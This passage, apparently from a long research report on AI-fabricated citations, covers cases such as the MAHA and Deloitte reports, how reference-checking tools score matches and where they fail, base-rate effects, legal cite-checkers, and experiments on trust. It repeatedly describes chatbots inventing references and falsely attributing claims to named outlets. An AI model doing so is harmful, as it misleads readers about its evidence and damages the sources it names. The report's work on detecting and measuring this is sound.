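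Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper also repeated claims from KPMG's report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. One widely repeated claim was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG credited this to its own research, but the figure for a very similar statement was 71% in its survey of chief executives from the same month. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations", and withdrawing the original report does not correct them. GPTZero also found newspapers using a report by Ernst & Young's Canadian firm that contained fabricated citations.

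### Where AI use was admitted

Only Deloitte admitted that AI had caused its false references, and it did so in a letter rather than in the report. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying that unverified AI-generated citations were "the most plausible explanation". This is an inference, though Malatsi could question the staff involved.

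The US government has not admitted using AI, and Deseret News (2025) reported that officials did not answer questions about it. But some web addresses in the MAHA report contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave in its output, according to a *Washington Post* story reprinted by the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. This is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT for part of the reference list. The most likely explanation for the missing studies is that ChatGPT invented them, but the markers don't prove this, since one was attached to a real article about baby formula.

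The evidence against KPMG is weaker. GPTZero argues, plausibly, that a person would not reword title after title so consistently, but it also relies on its own AI detector, which it sells. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

### Whether the conclusions survived

The US health department and Deloitte both insisted that the errors had not affected the substance of their reports. This can be true, because a writer can attach a fabricated citation to a correct statement. One way to test this claim is to see what happened to each statement once its false source was gone, as Tuquero did for the American report.

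| Subject | Original claim | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teenagers' mental health | 20–25% reported anxiety and 15–20% depression | A real survey report gives 21% and 17% |
| Drug advertising | Linked to "inappropriate parental requests for antidepressants" | "Believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs, citing data from 1994 to 2001 |
| Asthma | 25–40% of mild cases overprescribed | "Evidence of overprescription", with no figure |

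The defence holds for the first claim but not for the other two, which became vaguer. The asthma claim now cites a real study by Farber, but it covered one insurance programme in Texas, and Farber doesn't think it supports a national claim. Officials substituted a review by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers as the source for the comparison of therapy and medication, but Cuijpers told NOTUS that the review covered adults and could not be used for adolescents. Officials seem to have kept the conclusions and looked for sources to fit them.

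Deloitte has a better case because its main task was to compare software with the law and official policy, and an invented law book doesn't change what the software does. This defence is weaker for the legal parts of the report, where Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of *Amato*. Rudge told the *Australian Financial Review* that "you cannot trust the recommendations", in a story RealKM copied as *Deloitte AI report* (2025). But he told the *Guardian* he was reluctant to dismiss the whole report because other evidence supported its conclusions. That evidence is a reason to believe the conclusions, but it doesn't justify paying Deloitte for them, since the department had paid for independent assurance.

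Malatsi chose not to argue that the policy's proposals didn't depend on its reference list, though that may have been true for some of them. That defence fails almost completely for KPMG's report, even though most of its traceable references pointed to real sources. The case studies were the evidence that companies were already using AI agents, and several of the organisations in them said the claims were untrue or misleading.

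## How detection tools work and where they fail

A careful person needs a few minutes to check whether one reference is real, but a large conference receives hundreds of thousands at once. Software can do most of the searching. Nearly every tool runs some form of existence check, which searches databases for the cited work, and leaves doubtful cases to a person.

### The matching algorithm

The usual procedure has six steps:

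1. Extract the reference list from the document.
2. Split each reference into fields, such as authors, title, journal, year and DOI.
3. Search several databases for the title or the DOI.
4. Score how closely the best record matches the reference.
5. Accept the reference if the score is above a threshold.
6. Send the rest to a person.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that checks citations against databases. It first searches Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, for three candidate records. If the best one scores below 70, or a detail doesn't match, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. No single database is complete. Crossref is weaker on preprints, regional journals and older works, while OpenAlex covers more publications in languages other than English.

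Two measures of title similarity are common. One counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and divides by the length of the longer title. The other, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words the titles share by the number of distinct words across both. Thresholds vary a lot. Sakai and colleagues accepted titles at least 90% similar by the first measure. Bienz and colleagues accepted only perfect matches, which left about five to ten references per paper to check by hand.

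Naser combines three comparisons, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year)

The title part is a Jaccard index. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and a score of 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. Naser had a model with web access look up 75 references from each group. The model found all of the confirmed ones and 71 of the probable ones.

The table applies the formula to three references from published papers, giving no credit for a wrong year. *Testing Our Foundations* reproduces the first two, which are corrupted citations with real titles but no correct authors. The third, which Sakai's team found in a 2025 conference paper, is fabricated. Its link leads to an unrelated 2022 paper about a language model called Canine, so the table compares the reference with that paper.

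| Title in the reference | Title points | Author points | Year points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Conversing with Copilot" (shortened), dated 2024 instead of 2023 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| "Programming Is Hard" (shortened), correctly dated 2023 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", dated 2022 | 7.5 | 0 | 20 | 27.5 |

The invented title and the Canine title have nine words each and share only "for" and "language". That makes two shared words out of 16 different ones, or 0.125, which is worth 7.5 points.

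The formula easily rejects the fabricated citation but does less well with the two corrupted ones. Their authors are equally false, yet it rejects only the one that also has the wrong year. Any reference with the right title and year scores at least 80, whatever authors it lists.

Abbonato's tool penalizes false authors more heavily. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it takes the title score and subtracts half the percentage of real authors missing from the reference, so "Programming Is Hard" would get 100 − 50 = 50 before further deductions. Read literally, this rule would also give only 55 to a correct reference to a ten-author paper if it listed the first author and "et al."

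### Errors before the matching starts

Even a good scoring rule fails when a reference is badly extracted. Sakai's team found that a standard program for reading reference lists sometimes extracted only about 10 of a paper's 50 references, because it failed to follow the list onto another page.

İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, is a cautionary example. İlter ran 5,514 references from 50 AI survey papers through an automated check and reported that 17% were "phantoms" that led nowhere. By the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were matching failures that İlter put down to garbled text from the PDFs. Only 48 references, under 1% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

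The databases contain errors too. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was fine but the publisher's data file had garbled it, for instance by splitting the surname Chesñevar in two. Its researchers later searched by hand for 464 of the study's most suspicious references and confirmed 30 as "hallucinated", under a definition that includes real titles with invented authors.

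### Methods that need no database

Naser also trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to assess a reference from its text alone. It uses 27 features, such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. References that failed the database check had fewer authors on average, and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

The best version had an AUC, or "area under the curve", of 0.876. The curve plots the share of bad references a classifier catches against the share of good ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen bad reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. AUC is different from accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, which was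 79.1%.

The classifier's AUC averaged 0.834 on references from models excluded from its training data, and fell to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. The labels are a bigger problem, because Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated. More than half of those were probable matches, nearly all of which seem to be real works. So the classifier mostly learned to tell accurate references from inaccurate ones, rather than real works from invented ones. It could still help someone decide which references to look up first.

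Agreement between models is a simpler test. Titles given by only one of Naser's ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. This makes sense because models that have learned about the same real paper can all name it, while they tend to invent different fake ones. The prompts that supplied a list of papers may have inflated these figures somewhat. The method also discards real but obscure works that only one model names. It filters a chatbot's suggestions, so it is little use to an editor with a finished reference list.

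### Two large trials

For the *Nature* analysis, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which ran its Veracity tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample had equal numbers from five large publishers for each month. Veracity searched for each reference in scholarly databases and on the web. It treated a missing work as especially suspicious if databases cover the journal cited, since the work should then be easy to find. Each publication then got a risk score based on how many serious problems it had and how typical they were of AI.

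*Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 publications that the tool scored highest. They tried each suspicious reference's link or DOI first, then searched the web, then looked in the journal's archive. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 of the publications. In 22, the suspicious references were valid, and the other 13 cases remained unclear. The tool was therefore right about 65% to 78% of these publications, depending on the unclear cases. Some of the false alarms came from unusual formatting.

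If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. That estimate assumes that every publication the reporters did not check was clean, although the tool had found some risk in a few hundred of them.

The second trial was much larger but less informative about accuracy. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to check. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-alarm rate among sound references would have been no more than about 1.3%. Nobody has published how many of the 9,000 were fabricated, and the number of fabricated citations the tool missed is unknown.

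### Why most flags can be wrong

A detection tool can classify nearly every reference correctly and still be wrong about most of the references it flags. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in 2025. Suppose a tool catches 99% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If an editor ran it on 100,000 references with that rate of fabrication, it would flag about 267 fabricated references and 997 real ones.

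- About 270 of the references are fabricated, and the tool flags 267 of them.
- The other 99,730 are real, and the tool flags 997 of them.
- Of the 1,264 flags, 267 are right, which is 21%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of references that are fabricated. At the 1.91% that Zhao's team estimated for SSRN, about two thirds of the same tool's flags would be right. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* quotes a sceptic, Attard-Frost, who was impressed by GPTZero's advertised 99% accuracy but saw problems with using the tool at ICLR's scale.

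The tool in the example is still very useful, because a person has to check 1,264 references instead of 100,000. But that check has to happen before an editor acts on a flag, because an editor who rejected every flagged paper would mostly be punishing authors for real references.

The base rate also matters when reading a company's test results. Shmatko and Esau report GPTZero's own test of its tool on 98 difficult citations, 52 of them fake, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*. The tool caught 94.2% of the fakes, and 96.1% of the citations it flagged were in fact fake. Because more than half of the test set was fake, the 96.1% would not carry over to an ordinary reference list.

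In the company's other, more informative test, the tool called only two of 419 real citations from published papers fake. With that false-alarm rate and the PubMed Central base rate, about 35% of its flags would be correct. But two errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as low as 0.06%, which would make about 81% of flags correct, or as high as 1.7%, which would make about 13% correct.

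### An independent comparison

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three had problems, ranging from works nobody could find to wrong DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

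These false-alarm rates are far higher than the 1% in the example above. CheckIfExist flagged 48% of the sound references. If it did that on typical medical papers, only about one flag in 190 would point to a fabricated citation. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because all the references came from three documents and one badly parsed list could distort a tool's result. HalRef, for example, is designed for PDFs in the format of one group of conferences. But the comparison is still a good reason not to treat a free tool's result as final.

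The tools suit different users. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes its tool as running offline on an ordinary laptop in seconds, which would suit a reviewer who must keep a manuscript confidential. Guillaume Cabanac helped the French research agency CNRS build bibCheck, which also looks for retracted works and is free for CNRS scientists. bibCheck was not part of the comparison.

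Editors with little time should start with papers that have several flagged references, since those were the most likely to contain a bad one in Sakai's study of conference papers.

Some tools repair references as well as checking them. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise reference entries they had generated, using publisher records fetched by a program called clibib. The share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The test included only real papers. If a citation is fabricated, an automatic repair could replace it with the most similar real paper, creating a miscitation that a search for the paper would not reveal.

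### What the checks get wrong

Many of the false alarms come from works that no database covers, such as technical reports, software pages, older books and articles in regional journals. An author who cites research in Indonesian or Polish is therefore likely to get more flags than an equally careful author who cites only large English-language journals. GPTZero labels sources that are not online "unknown", which is fairer than calling them fake, but someone else still has to check them.

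Tools can also make the opposite error and accept a fabricated citation because it has a real DOI. İlter's program accepted a reference as valid if its DOI opened a page. Nearly two thirds of the fabricated citations with DOIs in the test by Linardon and colleagues would have passed this check. A tool can catch such citations by fetching the record behind the DOI and comparing its title and authors with the reference.

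Even a tool that compares titles can miss an invented work that is too similar to a real one. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla and Lee (2026) tested a checker on confirmed fabricated citations from a leading AI conference. It caught the great majority, and the few it missed closely resembled a single real paper. A more lenient matching threshold misses more of these fabrications, while a stricter one flags more real works with small errors in their titles.

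Citation-only entries can lead any tool that searches Google Scholar to accept a work that doesn't exist. Nonexistent works were being widely cited before chatbots. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes one with more than 500 citations in Web of Science, a major index. A tool should therefore require a document, or at least a publisher's record, before it accepts a work as real.

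To detect a miscitation, a person or a program has to read the cited work and compare it with the claim. An existence check cannot detect one, however good its databases are.

### Checkers for legal citations

Legal citations are easier to look up than scientific ones because a volume and page number normally lead to one decision. But the checker must also compare the names of the parties. The New Zealand Law Society's *AI tools for legal research* warns that the citation in an AI answer may exist but belong to a different case, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca*.

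Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* surveys products for American lawyers. The table lists what each product is supposed to check. These descriptions come from the companies or repeat their claims, and none is based on an independent test.

| Product | Does the case exist? | Does it support the text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearbrief | Yes | Yes, with a score for each sentence; also checks quotations |
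| BriefCatch RealityCheck | Yes | Yes; also checks quotations |
| Benchly Beyond Assure | Yes | Yes, with a score |
| LawDroid CiteCheck AI | Yes, using public databases | Not mentioned |
| CaseRead | Yes | Not mentioned |
| BrentWorks CiteSentinel | Yes | No |
| GroundTruth | Yes, using public records and court documents | Not mentioned |

CiteCheck AI searches CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and requires an 80% match, according to LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). That threshold could be too lenient for case names, depending on how the company measures similarity. "United States v. Farris" and "United States v. Harris" differ in one of 23 characters, so they are about 96% alike by a simple character count.

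Detection tools also have difficulty checking decisions that are available only through a commercial database. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) explains that when Clearbrief can't display a case because it is exclusive to Westlaw, the lawyer can upload a copy to complete the check. This works if the copy comes from Westlaw rather than from a chatbot.

The best evidence that software can find miscitations comes from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which describes a test of five models on legal citations that researchers had checked against Westlaw. When GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web repeatedly, it caught all of the non-existent citations, 82.6% of the misquotations and 84.0% of the instances where a brief misrepresented a decision. It also found more than ten typing errors in citations from briefs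 written before language models were available.

Those figures measure recall, the share of errors the model caught. A court would also need to know how often the model flagged sound citations. Most citations in most briefs are presumably sound, so even a modest false-alarm rate could give a judge's clerks more to read.

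## How false attribution affects trust

If a chatbot says a city has banned diesel cars when it hasn't, it has made a factual error. If it adds that the *Guardian* reported the ban on 3 March, it has also made a false statement about the *Guardian*. Critics say the false attribution makes the error worse for five reasons. It gives the claim credibility that the named source earned. It harms that source, which never made the claim and so has nothing to retract. The source has to check whether it published the report, and its true denial looks like concealment. False attribution also reduces trust in citations, even genuine ones. Researchers have measured parts of some of these effects, while others are supported only by argument and a few cases.

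### Borrowed credibility

Most of what people know comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. They disagree about why it is reasonable to believe testimony. David Hume thought the reason was experience, since people trust the kinds of witnesses who have usually been right. Thomas Reid thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Some recent philosophers hold that a speaker also assures the listener that a statement is true and takes responsibility if it turns out to be false.

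A false attribution misleads the reader on all three accounts. On Hume's account, the reader may have good evidence that the *Guardian* is usually accurate, but applies it to a report the *Guardian* never made. On Reid's, the reader has a reason to doubt a chatbot, because its makers warn that it makes mistakes, but the newspaper's name seems to remove that reason. On the assurance account, the reader believes that someone has vouched for the claim when no one has. Futurism quotes Chris Moran of the *Guardian* as writing that a trusted organisation's name "adds legitimacy and weight to a persuasively written fantasy".

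Hicks, Humphries and Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue more broadly in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", and that this makes the outputs bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A Language Log post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts but tries to deceive people about what he is up to.

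A reference implies that whoever wrote it found a document and perhaps read it. Readers do draw this inference. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) quotes a chatbot user who thought a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". When a model composes a reference from memory, nobody has found or read a document, so the reference misleads the reader about where the answer came from even if the claim is true. Frankfurt's point that bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is doing is more useful here than his point about indifference to truth, which applies equally to a plain false statement such as a wrong date.

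*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature website, objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't fit a system that is not an agent. Hicks and his co-authors partly anticipate this by separating "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. But it is odd to accuse a program of lacking concern if it could never have had any. Calling the model "indifferent" is also too strong if it means that nothing inside the model tracks what information it has, since Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. These distinctions matter little to readers, because a false reference misleads them whether or not the program has intentions.

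### Experiments on citations and trust

If a false attribution gains credibility from the source it names, people should trust an answer more when it comes with a source, even a bad one. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this in March 2024 with 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions on a website, which returned GPT-4 answers of at most three sentences. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links from a Google search for the answer, while others got links picked at random from those for other people's questions.

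On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, the team estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that the gain was 0.27 points smaller with random ones, or about 0.13. The abstract states that the increase "held true even when the citations were random", which omits that two thirds of it disappeared. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the remaining 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

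The loss is hard to explain, though. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants could see where a link led only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. If those answers alone caused the loss, participants would have had to rate them nearly three points lower. They rated the checked answers with random citations 7.55 on average, about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. Each person gave ten ratings, and some people are more trusting than others, so much of the gap between the 87 people with random links and the 110 with relevant ones may be chance. The experiment is fair evidence that a bracketed number raises trust a little, but it can't show how much relevance matters.

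*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment run that spring with 4,927 American adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The 785 people who saw reference links trusted the answers slightly more than the 814 who saw the same text without links, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to share the answer with a friend was 0.12 higher.

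Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", because trust was almost the same for valid and invalid references (a difference of 0.02). But in the invalid version, seven of the nine answers had only one reference each replaced. The other two were unchanged because Google's AI had already given hallucinated references for them. The experiment therefore suggests that people don't notice one bad link in an answer, but it doesn't show that a wholly invented reference list is as persuasive as a real one.

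Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers from models with search. They tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the team had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations correlated with users' preferences only slightly more strongly (a coefficient of 0.285) than irrelevant ones did (0.273). These correlations don't show that the citations caused the preferences, since a fuller answer may contain more citations of both kinds. People can also prefer an answer without trusting it.

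In June 2025 Warren and colleagues found a smaller effect. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Only some screenshots had source icons under the answer. The icons made little difference to trust, and any effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63. *Trust Me on This* (2026) also reports that people's trust did not always follow the quality of the answer.

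Citations may be more useful when checking them takes almost no effort. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window with the analysis behind a claim about data. Participants tended to judge correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than without any explanation. Citations should have this effect, but the ones tested led to calculations, not to newspapers or journals.

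Overall, the experiments suggest that citations raise trust slightly and that people often fail to notice bad ones. None of the experiments randomly varied the source's reputation, so they don't test whether a famous name raises trust more than an obscure one. Search Arena's votes give some reason to doubt that it does, since users slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia.

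### Harm to a source that never spoke

Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that a pharmaceutical journal published a paper citing an article that Ivan Oransky never wrote. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch and has spent years reporting on faulty papers. The citing paper criticised sites where scientists discuss published work, especially PubPeer, as open to misuse. Oransky could have corrected a mistake in his own writing, but he had to rely on the publisher to act on a false citation in someone else's paper.

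A newspaper can correct a faulty story on the page where people read it, but it can't attach a correction to an article that a chatbot invented, and it doesn't know who saw the chatbot's answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to write to the judges to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed opinions, but nobody sends such letters after a private chat.

The best evidence on whether readers blame the named source comes from *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), by the BBC and Ipsos. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 2,000 British adults in May 2025 and held six workshops with 36 people. Everyone in the survey saw an AI news summary with one of four kinds of error, and half also saw a note saying that journalists had found the error.

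| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Who is at fault for an error? | AI technology 20%, AI providers 18%, news providers 13% |
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | AI providers 36%, government or regulators 31% |
| Should news providers carry responsibility for content associated with their name? | 23% |
| Should the news source be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news? | 35% agreed "instinctively", a measure based on how fast they answered |

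The figures for news providers range from 13% to 35% because the questions differ. Agreeing with a statement about responsibility is easier than picking out the news provider as the one at fault. The 13% figure is probably the best guide to blame. Most people therefore put the fault elsewhere, but 13% is still a lot for organisations that didn't write the summary.

The EBU and BBC also cite a survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. These adults were predicting their own reactions, and the published results don't include a measure of trust in the outlet before and after people saw an error. One reason to treat such predictions carefully is that, in the same survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% instinctively agreed that they would question an AI summary.

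Some workshop participants became critical of the outlet. One woman who saw the BBC listed as a source for a faulty summary asked, "what's the BBC doing involved in this?" Another expected people to distrust the BBC, though she thought this would be unfair. According to the report, participants mostly blamed the AI tool for a wrong date, but were more likely to blame the named source when the error changed the meaning.

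These results are evidence of harm to named sources, but not of harm from invented articles, because the survey defined a sourcing error as a miscitation, a link to a news article that didn't contain the relevant information. The BBC also has an interest in the results, since it is a publisher named in these summaries. One result counts against the idea that false attribution is worse than ordinary error: 84% of people said factual errors would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary, while 76% said the same of errors of sourcing and attribution. However, that question covered only trust in the summary, and false attribution might do more harm to an outlet.

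### The cost of checking, and denials that sound like concealment

Anyone can check a city's website to see whether it has banned diesel cars. Checking whether the *Guardian* reported the ban some years ago is much harder, because the best evidence is in the newspaper's own records. *Guardian* staff therefore had to search for the article that ChatGPT invented in 2023.

This burden falls on the named source mainly when it keeps the only good record, as newspapers and archives do. For a court decision or a journal article, an outsider can check a public index, and often does. The hospital librarian who exposed the invented references in a paper on bowel surgery worked for neither the publisher nor the named journals. Retraction Watch reports that she then had to alert the publisher herself.

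Readers could save these people some work by checking answers, but most do so only occasionally. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% reported verifying answers some of the time, and only 14 people reported always doing so. One interviewee said she would click on a source but would probably not check the information if she was in a rush. Another had followed links to "websites that didn't exist". No one seems to have measured the total time named sources spend dealing with invented works, and the evidence consists of individual cases and librarians' accounts of their workload.

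When a search finds nothing, the supposed source has to deny that the work exists, and the denial can also look like concealment. Moran warned that invented references could feed conspiracy theories that newspapers had mysteriously removed articles. The Red Cross evidently had a similar worry when it told researchers that a missing reference doesn't mean the organization is withholding information.

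A newspaper that never published an article will deny having published it, but so might one that published the article and then suppressed it. The denial is therefore almost worthless as evidence to someone who suspects suppression. A false claim that a city has banned diesel cars is easier to disprove, because the city can point to its traffic rules and drivers can see diesel cars on the road.

How much this matters depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who knows that chatbots often invent articles can easily explain why one is missing, and should then find the newspaper's denial easy to accept. As more people learn that chatbots do this, the problem may shrink, except among those who already distrust the newspaper. The only evidence for this effect so far is reports of readers who didn't believe librarians. An experiment could measure it by showing people an invented article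 critical of a government, followed by the newspaper's denial, and asking whether they thought the newspaper had removed the article.

### Citations as a signal

An unchecked citation is useful to a reader only if true claims are more likely than false ones to have citations. Suppose a reader sees 500 true claims and 500 false ones, and 400 of the true claims have citations but only 50 of the false ones do, because it takes effort to find a source that seems to support a false claim. Then 400 of the 450 cited claims, or 89%, are true.

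Now suppose chatbots attach invented references to another 250 of the false claims. Of the 700 claims with citations, 400 are true, or 57%. The 400 genuine citations haven't changed, but each is weaker evidence to the reader that a claim is true. True claims used to be eight times as likely as false ones to have a citation, and now they are only a third more likely.

The size of this effect depends on where the reader finds the citation. It should be tiny in medical papers, because the share of fabricated references was far below 1% in both large audits. Rates this low don't justify distrusting medical papers' references in general.

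A chatbot's citation may carry little information even if it is genuine. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that models told to cite their sources gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers about the news. If a model adds links to nearly every answer, right or wrong, the presence of a link can't help the reader tell which answers are right. The study describes the result as "an illusion of evidentiary grounding".

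No one has measured whether people now trust genuine citations less. Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU argues that when people don't know what to trust, "they end up trusting nothing at all". The little experimental evidence available doesn't support him. Ding and colleagues expected participants who checked a random citation to trust later answers less, but found no significant drop. This evidence is weak because few people checked and they answered only ten questions each. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, a warning about errors raised by 11 percentage points the share of people who instinctively disagreed that they trust AI to summarise news. That is a reasonable distrust of AI summaries, but it doesn't show that people distrust citations in general.

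Some academics think reference lists were already a weak sign that a paper could be trusted. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests that journals and conferences should stop requiring long reference lists, many of which are perfunctory even when every work in them exists. It also points out that Einstein's paper on special relativity had no references. Dropping the requirement would remove many fabricated citations, but it would also make it harder for readers to check claims that depend on earlier work.

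### The case that miscitation matters more

A fabricated citation is much easier to expose than a miscitation. In the example above, a reader who searches for all 700 cited works can discard the 250 invented ones and get back to 89%. If those 250 had been miscitations, the search would have found the cited works, and the reader would have had to read them to find the problem.

A fabricated citation also gives readers reason to distrust whoever wrote it. One peer reviewer, commenting on the Retraction Watch article about the *Lancet* audit, called such references "black and white evidence" that the authors had not read what they cited. The reviewer keeps a list of names not to trust. A miscitation of a real source is harder to notice because the work looks competent unless someone opens the source.

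Fabricated citations can also accompany true claims. The American government's report on children's health cited an invented study of teenagers' mental health, but the real survey that replaced it gave similar figures. Readers who believed the report's numbers were misled about who had studied teenagers, but hardly about teenagers themselves. A plain false statement, by contrast, always gives a reader who accepts it a false belief about its subject.

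Mohammad Hosseini considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations a bigger problem than fabricated ones, and told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect them". That may be too pessimistic for law, where GPT-5 with search caught 84% of the misrepresented decisions in one test. But a bias in what authors choose to cite is harder to detect than a single miscitation. Another reader of the article mentioned "citation amnesia", the habit of leaving out papers that contradict the author. A reference list can have this problem even if every work in it is real and supports the sentence that cites it.

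Poor sources are also common in AI answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tested a government-funded service built to answer questions about the EU before a referendum. Experts objected to a source in over a third of the web-search answers they reviewed, nearly always because they found it untrustworthy or irrelevant.

Miscitations also share some of the effects that critics attribute to fabricated ones, as the table shows.

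| Effect | Does a miscitation have it too? | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrows credibility | Yes, and the link works | Experiments show small gains in trust from citations; none randomly varied the source's reputation |
| Harms the named source | Yes, but the source can point to what it published | Surveys of blame and expected trust, using real outlets and articles |
| Leaves the source to check | Rarely, since others can read the work | Individual cases only |
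| Makes a denial look like concealment | Hardly, since the work is there to read | Argument, with a few anecdotes |
| Weakens citations as a signal | Yes, and an existence check doesn't help | Audits measure how often references are fabricated, not how readers' trust in genuine ones changes |

Hosseini is probably right about what readers come to believe. Miscitations survive a quick check and may well be more common than invented works, so they are likely to mislead more people. The effects most specific to invented works fall on newspapers, libraries and archives, and there is the least data on these effects.

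The two kinds of harm can lead to different judgments of the same mistake. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Grove (2026) quotes Jim Miller, a professor who compares listing one AI-generated reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit. That comparison seems about right for an invented reference attached to a true remark in a paper's introduction. But if a reader asks an archive for the work, the archivist has to search just as long whether or not the remark was true.
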